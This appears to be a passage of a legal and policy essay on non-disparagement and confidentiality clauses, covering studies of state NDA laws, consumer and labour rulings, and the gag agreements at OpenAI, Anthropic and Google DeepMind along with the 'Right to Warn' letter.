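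As the researchers had predicted, financial news did not increase, because the laws freed people to discuss misconduct but not business secrets. If reporters had become more interested in Californian companies, coverage of their earnings should probably have grown too. But the data include only one year before California's laws took effect, which is a short time to establish that coverage had been moving in parallel. Classifying companies by headquarters is also rough, since a Californian company may have most of its staff in Texas. And like Sockin and colleagues, these researchers use "NDA" for both kinds of clause.

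If employers can no longer hide bad conditions, they have more reason to improve them. deHaan and colleagues tested this in what they describe as an early draft. They studied thirteen states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020, and compared offices and plants of the same company in states with and without a new law. This removes differences between companies, such as a new chief executive who cares about safety. They also compared sites on either side of a state border, where local economies are more alike.

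After the laws, workplace safety and other working conditions improved, and companies filled vacancies faster. Hiring sped up most for jobs that people cannot do from home and jobs whose conditions are hard for applicants to judge. The companies also kept more of their staff and became more profitable, but the profit finding is less secure because the study had no profit figures for separate states.

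The authors explain why employers gained from limits on gag clauses they had chosen to use. A company that gives up the clauses on its own exposes itself to criticism, but applicants cannot tell that it has done so and may still distrust its good reputation. A law that binds every employer makes the absence of complaints more believable, so workplace improvements become a better way to attract staff.

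These results call for caution because the period includes the pandemic, which affected injuries, working hours and hiring differently from state to state. Comparing sites within a company does not remove those differences. The thirteen states also include New York, whose law will probably have little effect, according to the Stanford brief. Weak laws may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, or the stronger laws may have produced most of the improvement. deHaan and colleagues also cite a study with contrary results. Koenraadt and others found that employers did not improve their safety measures after employees posted Glassdoor reviews about safety, and that government inspections prompted by whistleblowers became less frequent.

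### Harassment reviews and catastrophic risk

None of this research measures whether employees would warn the public about a catastrophe. The laws it covers mostly let people describe unlawful treatment at work. A researcher at a frontier AI company who thought its newest model was dangerous but legal would have been no freer to say so after SB 1300 than before it, so neither her silence nor her decision to speak would be evidence of how well the law worked.

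The researcher also holds a different kind of evidence. The extra speech in the studies came from people whose best evidence was their own experience. An employee can recognise and describe a manager's harassment without revealing how a product works. But to show that a model is dangerous, the researcher might need to publish test results or training methods, which these laws still let employers protect.

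Glassdoor ratings also combine the views of very many people, so economists can detect a 6% change. At an AI company, perhaps five people understand a particular danger, and the public may need only one of them to speak. Economists can't tell from an average across millions of reviews whether that person would.

Injuries and unfilled vacancies are common enough for researchers to count before and after a new law, but catastrophes are rare. If a warning led a company to fix a danger in time, researchers might be unable to tell it from a false alarm.

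## Laws and rulings that protect criticism itself

Whistleblower and harassment laws mostly protect people who report something unlawful or dangerous. They do little for someone who thinks a company is badly run or its product is poor, since neither is usually illegal. A few laws and rulings also protect that kind of criticism while still letting companies keep their secrets.

### Customers' reviews

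Some businesses put non-disparagement clauses in the terms their customers accept, often in the fine print, as Levy (2016) notes in *Consumer Review Fairness Act Will Provide Welcome Protection for Online Commenters*, a statement for the advocacy group Public Citizen. A hotel could use such a clause to charge a guest for posting online that her room was dirty, even if that was true. The *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* (U.S. Congress, 2016) made these terms void in December of that year.

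The Act protects any written, spoken or pictorial review of a business's goods, services or conduct. Because it covers conduct, a hotel guest could criticise how the manager treated the cleaners as well as the state of her room. The hotel's terms may not forbid her review or charge her a fee for it. They also may not make her hand over the copyright, which could let the hotel demand that a website take the review down.

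A review does not have to be fair to be protected. A hotel's terms may forbid reviews that are clearly false or misleading, abusive, or obscene, but they may not forbid a review just because it is negative. If the hotel thinks a guest lied, it can still sue her for defamation, but it has to prove its case under the ordinary rules.

The Act preserves any duty of confidentiality imposed by law. It also lets a contract forbid customers to disclose trade secrets, commercial or financial information "considered privileged or confidential", or medical and personnel files whose release would clearly invade somebody's privacy. These exceptions closely follow the Freedom of Information Act's list of what the federal government may withhold. If a software company lets a customer try an unreleased program under its standard terms, it can forbid her to reveal how the program works, but not to write that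 she found it a waste of time.

A business also breaks the law by offering a customer a contract with one of the void terms, so the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act before the business has threatened anybody. This matters because a customer who reads the clause and deletes her draft review will never challenge it in court.

The Act covers only "form contracts", meaning standard terms that a business imposes on an individual without a meaningful chance to negotiate. Many employees sign contracts on the same basis, but the Act expressly excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, and Congress gave no reason in the text. If the imaginary researcher also subscribes to her old company's chatbot, her severance agreement can still stop her from calling it unreliable, even though the subscription terms cannot.

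### Doctors and their patients

Suppressing criticism of a health plan can do more harm than suppressing criticism of a hotel, where a bad stay usually means lost money and a night's lost sleep. U.S. Healthcare, a health plan company, made doctors promise not to undermine confidence in it, which kept patients from hearing things that could affect their health. If a plan pays a doctor more for ordering fewer tests, she has a reason not to recommend one. A patient who doesn't know about the payment has less reason to seek a second opinion.

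The clause could also cover medical advice. A doctor who told a patient that the plan did not cover the best treatment for his illness might well "undermine the confidence" he had in the company. She would be telling the truth, and the lack of coverage might even be listed in the plan's own documents.

The company dropped the clause after David Himmelstein's editorial, and many states banned such terms. Congress followed with the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. Under that law, private health plans that serve patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, may not restrict what doctors tell those patients about their health or treatment, including treatment the plan does not cover.

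The federal rule protects a doctor's advice to her own patient. It does not mention newspaper articles or editorials like Himmelstein's, so a plan could obey it and still ask doctors not to attack the company in the press.

### The two clauses in *McLaren Macomb*

Federal labour law applies directly to employment contracts. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions, and another section forbids employers from interfering with that right. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces both.

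In June 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently laid off eleven employees who had mainly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre. It offered them severance pay if they signed an agreement, and all eleven signed. They promised to keep the agreement's terms secret from everyone except their spouses and professional advisers, unless a court or government agency compelled disclosure. They also promised never to tell the hospital's employees or the public anything that "could disparage or harm the image of" the hospital, its affiliates or their staff. Anyone who broke these promises would owe damages and the hospital's legal fees.

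The NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023) held that a hospital had broken the law by offering employees an agreement that banned criticism and required secrecy. The ban on criticism had no end date and covered every labour dispute at the hospital, including those from outside the employees' own time there. It would have forbidden an employee to say that the hospital had violated labour law. The secrecy clause prevented her from showing the agreement to a union or advising a former colleague who had received the same offer.

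The hospital had not tried to enforce either clause, but the Board said it did not have to wait for that. Under the Act, an employer interferes with employees' rights if its conduct would reasonably tend to discourage them from using those rights, even if it did not intend to discourage them or did not succeed. The hospital had offered severance pay only if employees gave up those rights, when they had just lost their jobs and were in a poor position to bargain.

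The Board also reasoned that if only signed agreements counted, employers could offer unlawful terms to everybody and see who accepted. The Board could then step in only if somebody who had signed came forward despite the restriction. It cited *Clark Distribution Systems*, a 2001 case in which an employee who had signed such an agreement refused to help a Board investigator because he was afraid of losing his severance pay and being sued.

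An employee's silence can also hurt her colleagues, for instance if they need her as a witness. The Board, quoting an earlier decision, said that the future rights of employees and "the rights of the public may not be traded away". This resembles the argument that a person who sells her own speech cannot also sell her listeners' interest in hearing it.

The hospital's agreement contained a separate promise not to disclose confidential, privileged or proprietary information. The Board did not analyse that promise or declare it lawful, but its order did not prohibit it. The hospital could therefore comply with the order and still use a contract to protect patients' records.

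### Which critics the ruling protects

The Board's ruling protects an employee's public statements only if they relate to a labour dispute and are not "disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue". The limit comes from the Supreme Court's 1953 decision about the television station that fired employees for attacking the quality of its programmes. A former greeter at the hospital could tell a newspaper that staff shortages had exhausted her colleagues, but she would have a weaker claim to protection if she said only that the surgeons were incompetent.

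The Board accepted that an employer might lawfully ask for a "narrowly tailored" waiver of these rights, but it did not define the term. It pointed to earlier agreements in which employees gave up only their own existing legal claims.

The ruling protects non-union employees too, but it generally does not protect supervisors, according to *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy. The labour Act gives supervisors no section 7 rights. This excludes many of the people who know most about a company's decisions. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director at Facebook, would probably have counted as a supervisor if she managed staff there.

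### Where the ruling stands in 2026

In two decisions from 2020, *Baylor* and *IGT*, the Board had allowed employers to offer such clauses unless the circumstances were coercive. It reasoned that employees could refuse to sign without losing anything they had already earned. *McLaren Macomb* overruled both decisions, and the hospital challenged the change in court.

In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit enforced the Board's order in full but did not endorse its new rule. The hospital had laid off the employees without bargaining with their union, then offered them the agreements without telling the union. The judges thought reasonable employees could infer from this that the hospital meant to use the agreements to interfere with their rights. The offer was therefore unlawful even under the 2020 decisions, so the court did not have to decide whether the wording of the clauses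 alone made it unlawful.

The court noted that since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that also weakened the SEC's position, it no longer had to defer to the Board's reading of the Act. Another employer could therefore challenge the rule without having to overcome that deference. A court would have more reason to decide such a challenge if the employer had dealt properly with its union or had no union.

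The Board itself may drop the rule first. In February 2025 its acting General Counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the agency's guidance on *McLaren Macomb*, according to McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review* (2026). His successor, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to overrule the decision in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*. In a memo to regional offices, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey tells them to keep prosecuting under existing law in the meantime. But employees cannot bring these cases themselves, so they depend on a General Counsel who thinks the rule is wrong.

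Republicans gained a 3–1 majority on the Board in August 2026, giving them the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent (Troutman, *2026 NLRB Update*, 2026). The next month the Board abandoned *Lion Elastomers*, a 2023 ruling that had protected some employees who used abusive language during union activity. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) describes this as the new majority's first change of precedent and predicts more.

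According to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), the Board presented its September decision as merely recognising that a federal appeals court had already thrown out the 2023 ruling at issue in that case. The Sixth Circuit did not overturn the *McLaren Macomb* rule, so the Board may have to overrule it openly to end it. The Board had apparently not done so by the start of December 2026.

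### *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore*

In 2012 Ashley Overbey called the Baltimore police to report a burglary at her home, and officers arrested her. She sued them, alleging excessive force, and the city settled in 2014 for $63,000. The settlement contained what the city called a non-disparagement clause, but the clause restricted facts as well as criticism. She could say publicly only that the parties had reached a satisfactory settlement.

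When the *Baltimore Sun* reported the deal, hostile comments about her appeared on its website, and she replied with her own account of the arrest. The city decided she had broken the clause and withheld half the money, $31,500.

In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the clause was void. The majority said that Overbey had promised to give up her First Amendment right to criticise the government, and that a court should not enforce such a promise if the public interest outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. It found that the public had a strong interest in hearing from people who accused the police of misconduct. The city argued that Overbey should not collect money meant to pay for her silence when she had not been silent. The majority found it hard to distinguish that money from "hush money" and refused to help a government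 get the silence it had paid for.

Overbey's case was easier because the other party was a city. Lawyers dispute whether a court's enforcement of a private promise counts as state action, but a city's decision to withhold money from a critic plainly does. The city also had a weaker reason for wanting silence than a private party would. Citizens can't hold the government to account without knowing how the police behave, and a government has no legitimate interest in escaping their judgement.

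The Baltimore Brew, a local news website, had joined the lawsuit because the city's settlements kept people from talking to its reporters. The court also allowed the Brew's claim to proceed. In most disputes over gag clauses, the people who would have heard the information are not parties to the case.

### What carries over to private employers

An employer can object that employees, unlike customers, owe it loyalty. That is a reason to let a company stop its current staff from running down its products, but it doesn't explain why a former employee should stay silent for life.

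Payment is a better reason to treat customers and employees differently. A hotel guest gets nothing extra for giving up her right to post a review, but a departing employee may get a large sum for promising not to criticise the company. The difference is much smaller for somebody like Kimmel, who had to accept his employer's standard clause to get the job. The reasoning behind the Consumer Review Fairness Act therefore applies better to clauses that employers impose when they hire people than to settlements that employees negotiate with a lawyer's help.

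Criticism is also easier to separate from secrets when the critic is a customer, because a hotel guest rarely knows the hotel's secrets. An employee's most useful criticism often depends on inside information. If Congress extended the Act as written to employment contracts, the imaginary researcher could argue from published papers that her old company's safety team was too small. But the company could say that the unpublished test results behind her concern were confidential commercial information, which the Act lets a contract protect.

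The rules for doctors rest partly on a doctor's duty to give her patients honest advice, which exists apart from any contract with a health plan. A plan that restricts her advice is asking her to breach that duty. Most employees have no such duty to their employer's customers. The concern for safety applies more easily to other employees, since people can be hurt by a danger they never hear about, whether or not a professional had a duty to warn them. But the federal rule protects advice about an individual patient's treatment, and protecting an employee who wanted to warn the public would require a much broader rule.

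Labour law might protect the researcher's remark about the safety team, depending on what she was complaining about. If she and her colleagues were working eighty-hour weeks because the company had hired too few testers, and she was not a supervisor, she could argue that the remark was a complaint about working conditions. She would have more trouble if she meant only that the company was about to release a dangerous product, because section 7 protects employees' interests at work, not the public's interest in safe products.

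The Board banned even offering a clause because a clause can deter an employee from speaking as soon as she reads it. That reason does not depend on labour law in the same way, since it applies whatever she wanted to say. A legislature could use it to forbid employers to offer bans on other kinds of criticism, as Congress forbade businesses to offer customers bans on reviews.

The *Overbey* decision is the hardest to apply to a private company, because the First Amendment does not require a company to tolerate criticism. The court's test resembles contract law's public policy defence, and Garfield would have judges weigh similar interests in private cases. But a private employee usually must show that the public interest *clearly* outweighs the interest in enforcing her promise, and she cannot rely on the special importance of criticising the government. Even former government employees may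 not get as much protection as Overbey, who was a private citizen who had called the police for help. Frank Snepp had made his promise to the CIA as its employee, and the Supreme Court let the government take his profits for breaking it.

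## The clauses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a "general release", an exit agreement with both kinds of clause. The confidentiality clause covered the agreement's own terms and any money paid under it. The non-disparagement clause forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI made to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. Since the clause listed defamatory statements separately, "disparaging" statements presumably included true ones. A former employee could perhaps have complained to a friend without aiming to harm the company's reputation, but could not safely have published an article calling it careless about safety.

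*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which reprints this wording, traces such agreements back to at least 2017. It says that more than 500 former employees might have signed one, but it relies on an incomplete list of past staff and not on the signatures themselves. It also says that anyone who broke the agreement could owe unlimited damages. The agreement did make a signer who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", but the company would still have had to prove them.

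### The threat to vested equity

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox on 17 May 2024, revealed that OpenAI also threatened to take away all of an employee's vested equity if she refused to sign its agreement, or signed and then broke it. The agreement banned her from criticising the company for life. Her equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that Willison reposted. OpenAI could have cancelled her shares without going to court, and she would have had to sue to get them back.

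Employees' earlier contracts reportedly said they would lose even vested units if they refused to sign a general release when they left. OpenAI could therefore argue that they had never owned the units unconditionally. But a release normally means giving up legal claims, and a new employee reading the contract would not have guessed that it also meant promising never to criticize the company.

Piper's second article, published the following Wednesday, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under one separation letter, which Hasnain quotes on a personal blog, the departing employee had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain" her vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which reprints the article's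 opening, describes the threat to vested equity as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual".

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then switched from saying it could cancel his equity to saying it could prevent him from selling it, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. This threat was nearly as serious, because OpenAI was a private company and its staff could sell their equity only on occasional dates that it allowed. Someone excluded from those sales might own millions of dollars on paper and be unable to spend them.

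Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They say the company backed down after the press coverage. The following month he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a human can. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the interview. His remark revealed no secret but would probably have breached the clause. His refusal did not cancel any confidentiality agreement he had signed while he worked there, so he still could not freely publish internal evidence for his claim.

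The threat affected people differently. Beth Barnes, the METR researcher who thought confidentiality silenced more people than non-disparagement did, had signed the agreement and sold all her equity in 2023. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never influenced what she said, but that signing probably had, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies could trust her with confidential information. Someone who had not yet sold their equity might have worried more about the threat.

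The forum post also listed former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI for governments and independent organisations, and argued that the public could not trust them to judge a company they had promised not to criticise. One commenter doubted that the agreements had constrained them much, because evaluators already avoid criticising companies publicly to avoid seeming partisan. That is probably true most of the time, but as another commenter replied, evaluators sometimes have strong reasons to speak out, and then a personal incentive to keep quiet matters a great deal, especially if nobody else knows about it.

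### What Sam Altman said he knew

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the first article a day after it appeared. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said this embarrassed him, and added that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

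OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but it may not have needed to. A company doesn't have to carry out a threat if most people sign because of it and then obey the agreement, and Piper reported that most former employees had given in.

The leaked papers made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. He had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity as leverage over former employees. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet his signature was on the letter that told an employee to sign within 60 days.

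Altman may have told the truth about what he knew, because chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and a signature does not prove that the signer read the document. Kwon's explanation is weaker, because the condition appeared in one plain sentence of a letter to a departing employee.

In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of these practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. The declaration was part of a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov may have heard what Altman told staff while he was at OpenAI, but by the time of the declaration he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

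### How OpenAI released its former staff

In a May 2024 memo, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. In the same memo, it released some of them from the ban on criticism but told others only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her from the bans on disparagement and solicitation in the general release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar terms in other documents she had signed. She was unsure what legal force the email had, because the original agreement said that it could be changed only in writing signed by both parties.

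She would probably have been safe, because a court is unlikely to punish somebody for speaking after the company told her in writing that she could, and many courts let a party give up its own contractual rights without the other side's signature. But she would have had to pay a lawyer to find that out, and the lawyer could only have told her she was probably safe. If OpenAI had attached a one-page release with its own signature and a space for hers, she could have signed it and stopped worrying.

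OpenAI did not release people whose agreements bound both sides. This exception reportedly covered Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist. An employee who negotiated a promise from OpenAI in return for her own may value it, and the company might reasonably say that the two promises belong together. But OpenAI could have let her choose whether to keep or end both. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate mutual terms, so the exception may have kept those who knew the most from criticizing the company.

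### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC, and required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up SEC whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement and to make it tell current and former staff that they could report violations.

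The alleged conduct resembles conduct that the SEC had already penalised under Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the agency. NeuStar had paid a penalty for banning disparagement, KBR for requiring employees to get approval, and other companies for requiring employees to waive whistleblower awards. If the whistleblowers described the contracts accurately, the SEC would not have needed to reinterpret its rule to act on them.

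OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Removing those terms addressed only one of the allegations. If employees had needed the company's permission to give regulators confidential information, they would still have needed it after May 2024 unless OpenAI had also changed that term. Correcting a contract also does not excuse earlier versions, as the J.P. Morgan case showed.

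OpenAI is not known to have faced any penalty or public finding over the complaint. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the allegations, lost interest or never looked into them.

### Anthropic's secret agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that promise. He said he relied on private information he could not share. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

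Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement and published parts of it. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark could break the promise if it was disparaging. Both sides also promised to keep secret the "terms and existence" of the agreement and the circumstances that led to his departure.

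Nanda's non-disparagement clause exempted protected disclosures under British whistleblowing law, reports of crimes to the police and reports of regulatory breaches to a regulator. He could therefore have told a regulator that Anthropic was breaking the law, but he could not have told a newspaper that its strategy was reckless, or even explained to a friend why he was avoiding the subject.

Nanda had signed under fairly good conditions. Anthropic gave him a cash payment, did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned, and paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. Neither Nanda nor the lawyer challenged the hidden ban on criticism. Nanda later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. Legal advice and a fair payment may not be enough to make employees think hard about a clause whose drawbacks they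 may not feel for years.

Anthropic released him from both clauses when he asked. He then said that he had little to disparage and broadly admired the company, although he worried that it was pushing AI capabilities forward and making the race between developers worse. Until then, people could have suspected far harsher criticism if they knew about the agreement, or assumed he had none if they didn't.

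Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded for the company in the forum discussion. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this.

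Nanda's agreement was not unclear, since it said that its own existence was confidential, and Habryka objected to McCandlish's wording on the same grounds. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. This conceded the substance of Habryka's accusation, though Habryka had wanted a direct admission. One commenter suggested that McCandlish might not have known what every contract said.

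A start-up founder in the discussion defended both clauses as ordinary. His investors and his law firm had each given him a severance template that contained them. He argued that dismissed employees often don't fully know why they lost their jobs, and that a company cannot easily correct them in public without legal risk. Secrecy about the agreement also stops other employees from demanding the same money in different circumstances. That is a fair reason to hide the amount, but a company could do so and still let people say that they had promised not to criticise the company.

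McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. Another commenter asked whether it would still enforce them against other criticism. Anthropic released Nanda completely, which suggests it would at least release others who asked, but Nanda warned that he could not guarantee the same for everyone. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

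In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. The company could still use the clauses, but not to stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that a clause existed. This removes the secrecy that made Nanda's agreement so misleading. But Anthropic can revise the policy on its own, and the commitment does not protect employees who criticise its treatment of staff rather than its safety record.

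### A lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's agreements and Anthropic's severance agreements bound people as they left. At Google DeepMind in London, some researchers had promised silence while they still worked there. The promise became public in October 2026, when two of them resigned over Google's military work.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left early that month. On 21 October he posted on X a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause was in a document called a confidentiality agreement, so an employee who went by the title would have expected to protect Google's secrets and might have missed the ban on criticism.

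Kirsch had complained about the clause in September through a formal protected disclosure, and he says nothing changed. Section 43J voids British gag clauses that block protected disclosures. Such a law would have applied whether or not the contract mentioned it, but an employee who read only the contract would not have known that.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, worked her last day at Google DeepMind on 20 October after three years there. In a farewell letter on her website, she called the job her worst work experience and said she no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day the BBC published an interview in which she said her contract barred her, at least in principle, from ever criticising Google, IBTimes UK reported.

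Most of what she told the BBC required no secret information. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that she said Google's growing military work made her "feel ashamed" to work there. The company's agreement with the Pentagon had been public since April. Her remark criticises Google, so it would breach a ban on all criticism. British whistleblowing law would probably not protect it, because saying she felt ashamed gives no specific facts about wrongdoing or danger.

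A confidentiality clause would have mattered more in the resignation of Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June after more than two years working on AI safety there. In a July blog post, he wrote that senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign such a deal with the Pentagon, and that it had then signed one, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. If the managers gave that assurance privately, a broad confidentiality clause would cover it even though it has no value to a competitor. Turner's readers could use it to judge how far to trust the company's assurances, which they could not have done from Liguori's expression of shame alone.

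After Liguori's interview, other British staff checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. The *Washington Post* reviewed one and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of Google's reaction. Dozens of people joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji of "1984", the title of George Orwell's novel. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and suspected it was meant "to basically intimidate people". Another complained, according to NDTV, that insiders are often the public's only way to find out about AI's harms.

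Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect" of non-disparagement clauses from its terms for new employees. New employees therefore still promise not to criticise Google while they work there, a restriction that is easier to defend because they can end it by leaving. The change did not amend existing contracts, and Google did not say whether it would amend them.

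Google also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, that staff could raise concerns through dedicated channels, and that its policies forbade retaliation. Liguori told the BBC that people feared retaliation and felt watched. Employees can be afraid even when a company's policies are sincere, and a lifetime ban in the contract gives them a reason to doubt those policies.

Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, defends the staff's demand but adds that criticising her employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or object to a decision the company was entitled to make. All of this is true of Liguori, whose complaint was partly a moral objection to lawful contracts. That is a reason for readers to hear Google's side as well as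 hers, but it does not explain why Google should be able to keep hers from them.

### What the Right to Warn letter asks for

In June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first article, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

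Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It also would not retaliate for such criticism by "hindering" any vested economic benefit, which covers blocking the sale of shares as well as cancelling them.

The first principle rejects only bans on criticism about risk, so a company that accepted it could still stop a former employee from calling its products overpriced or its chief executive rude. Some criticism is harder to classify. A former employee who says she resigned because she had lost confidence in the leadership may mean that the leaders are reckless with dangerous technology or that they are bad managers, and often she means both. Liguori's objection to military AI would probably count as a concern about risk, but a company could argue that it was a political disagreement.

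The letter's second principle would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The anonymity would be verifiable, so employees could check that the company cannot identify them rather than having to trust it. They could then show confidential evidence, such as an unpublished test result, to people able to judge it without revealing it to a rival.

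Anthropic already had a reporting line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee said in 2024 that people could file reports through an outside platform, even after leaving the company, and exchange messages with the recipient without giving their names. Reports went to McCandlish, then the officer in charge of the policy, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, handled them. The line met part of the second principle, but reports did not go to a regulator or an independent organisation. The employee also conceded that no platform can conceal the identity of someone who reports a fact that only they know.

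The third principle would let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with these bodies, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". The signers accept part of what companies want from confidentiality clauses. A researcher who disliked a training method's effects on the labour market still could not publish the method. But the principle protects less company information than most confidentiality clauses do. A broad clause would cover a manager's decision to ignore the testers, but that decision is neither a trade secret nor, in any ordinary sense, intellectual property.

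A company could try to close this gap by claiming more intellectual property. If it copied the wording of Wigand's settlement, it could say that every internal email was its property. The word "appropriately" would do little to settle such a dispute, because the letter does not specify who decides what is appropriate. "Other intellectual property interests" is also vaguer than "trade secret", a term a court would understand.

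Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shares risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. The signers agree that people should not release more confidential information than necessary, and that concerns should go through an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public.

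So the letter would permit public disclosure of confidential information when a proper process had failed, and perhaps also when the company had never set one up. Allowing disclosure in the second case would give a company a strong reason to create a process, since without one it would lose the chance to hear the concern privately. It would also be riskier for the company, because an employee could go to a newspaper before anyone had a chance to correct her.

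The letter does not define failure. Suppose an employee reports that a model helps users make a dangerous chemical, and an independent organisation studies her evidence and concludes in good faith that she is wrong. The process has worked, but it looks to her like a failure because the model is still in use. The letter also sets no deadline like the usual three months in the EU's whistleblower directive. An agreed deadline and a written answer from the independent organisation would make the fourth principle much easier to apply.

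The fourth principle is also unclear about trade secrets. The third requires that they be protected, but the fourth mentions only confidential information and does not repeat the condition. The most sensible reading is that an employee could reveal a trade secret if she could not describe the danger without it, and then only as much of it as she needed. In the example of the dangerous chemical, she could reveal that the model had failed its tests. She would not need to explain how the company trained the model, and she certainly should not publish the recipe for the chemical.

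Kirsch roughly followed the order that the letter proposes. He raised the clause inside Google in September, saw no change, and published it in October. The disclosure let his colleagues find out what they had signed, and it would not help a competitor build anything.

All four principles depend on companies keeping their promises. Even if an employer keeps its promise not to sue, a customer or partner that partly owns the information may sue the employee.

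### Deleting, releasing and promising not to enforce

Between them, the three companies used several remedies for bans on criticism. The remedies give employees very different degrees of certainty, though they can look alike from the outside because each lets a spokesperson say that former employees are free to speak.

| What the company does | Whom it helps | What could still go wrong for her | Example |
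|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the clause from its standard contracts | People who sign later | Older contracts stay in force, and a later exit agreement may bring the clause back | All three companies, though Google deleted only the part that applied after employment |
| Releases people who have signed | The people it releases | She may doubt that an email is enough, if her contract requires both signatures | OpenAI's emails, Anthropic's release of Nanda |
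| Promises not to enforce the clause | Anybody the promise covers | The clause remains, and the company may change its mind | Google's promise about people who have left |
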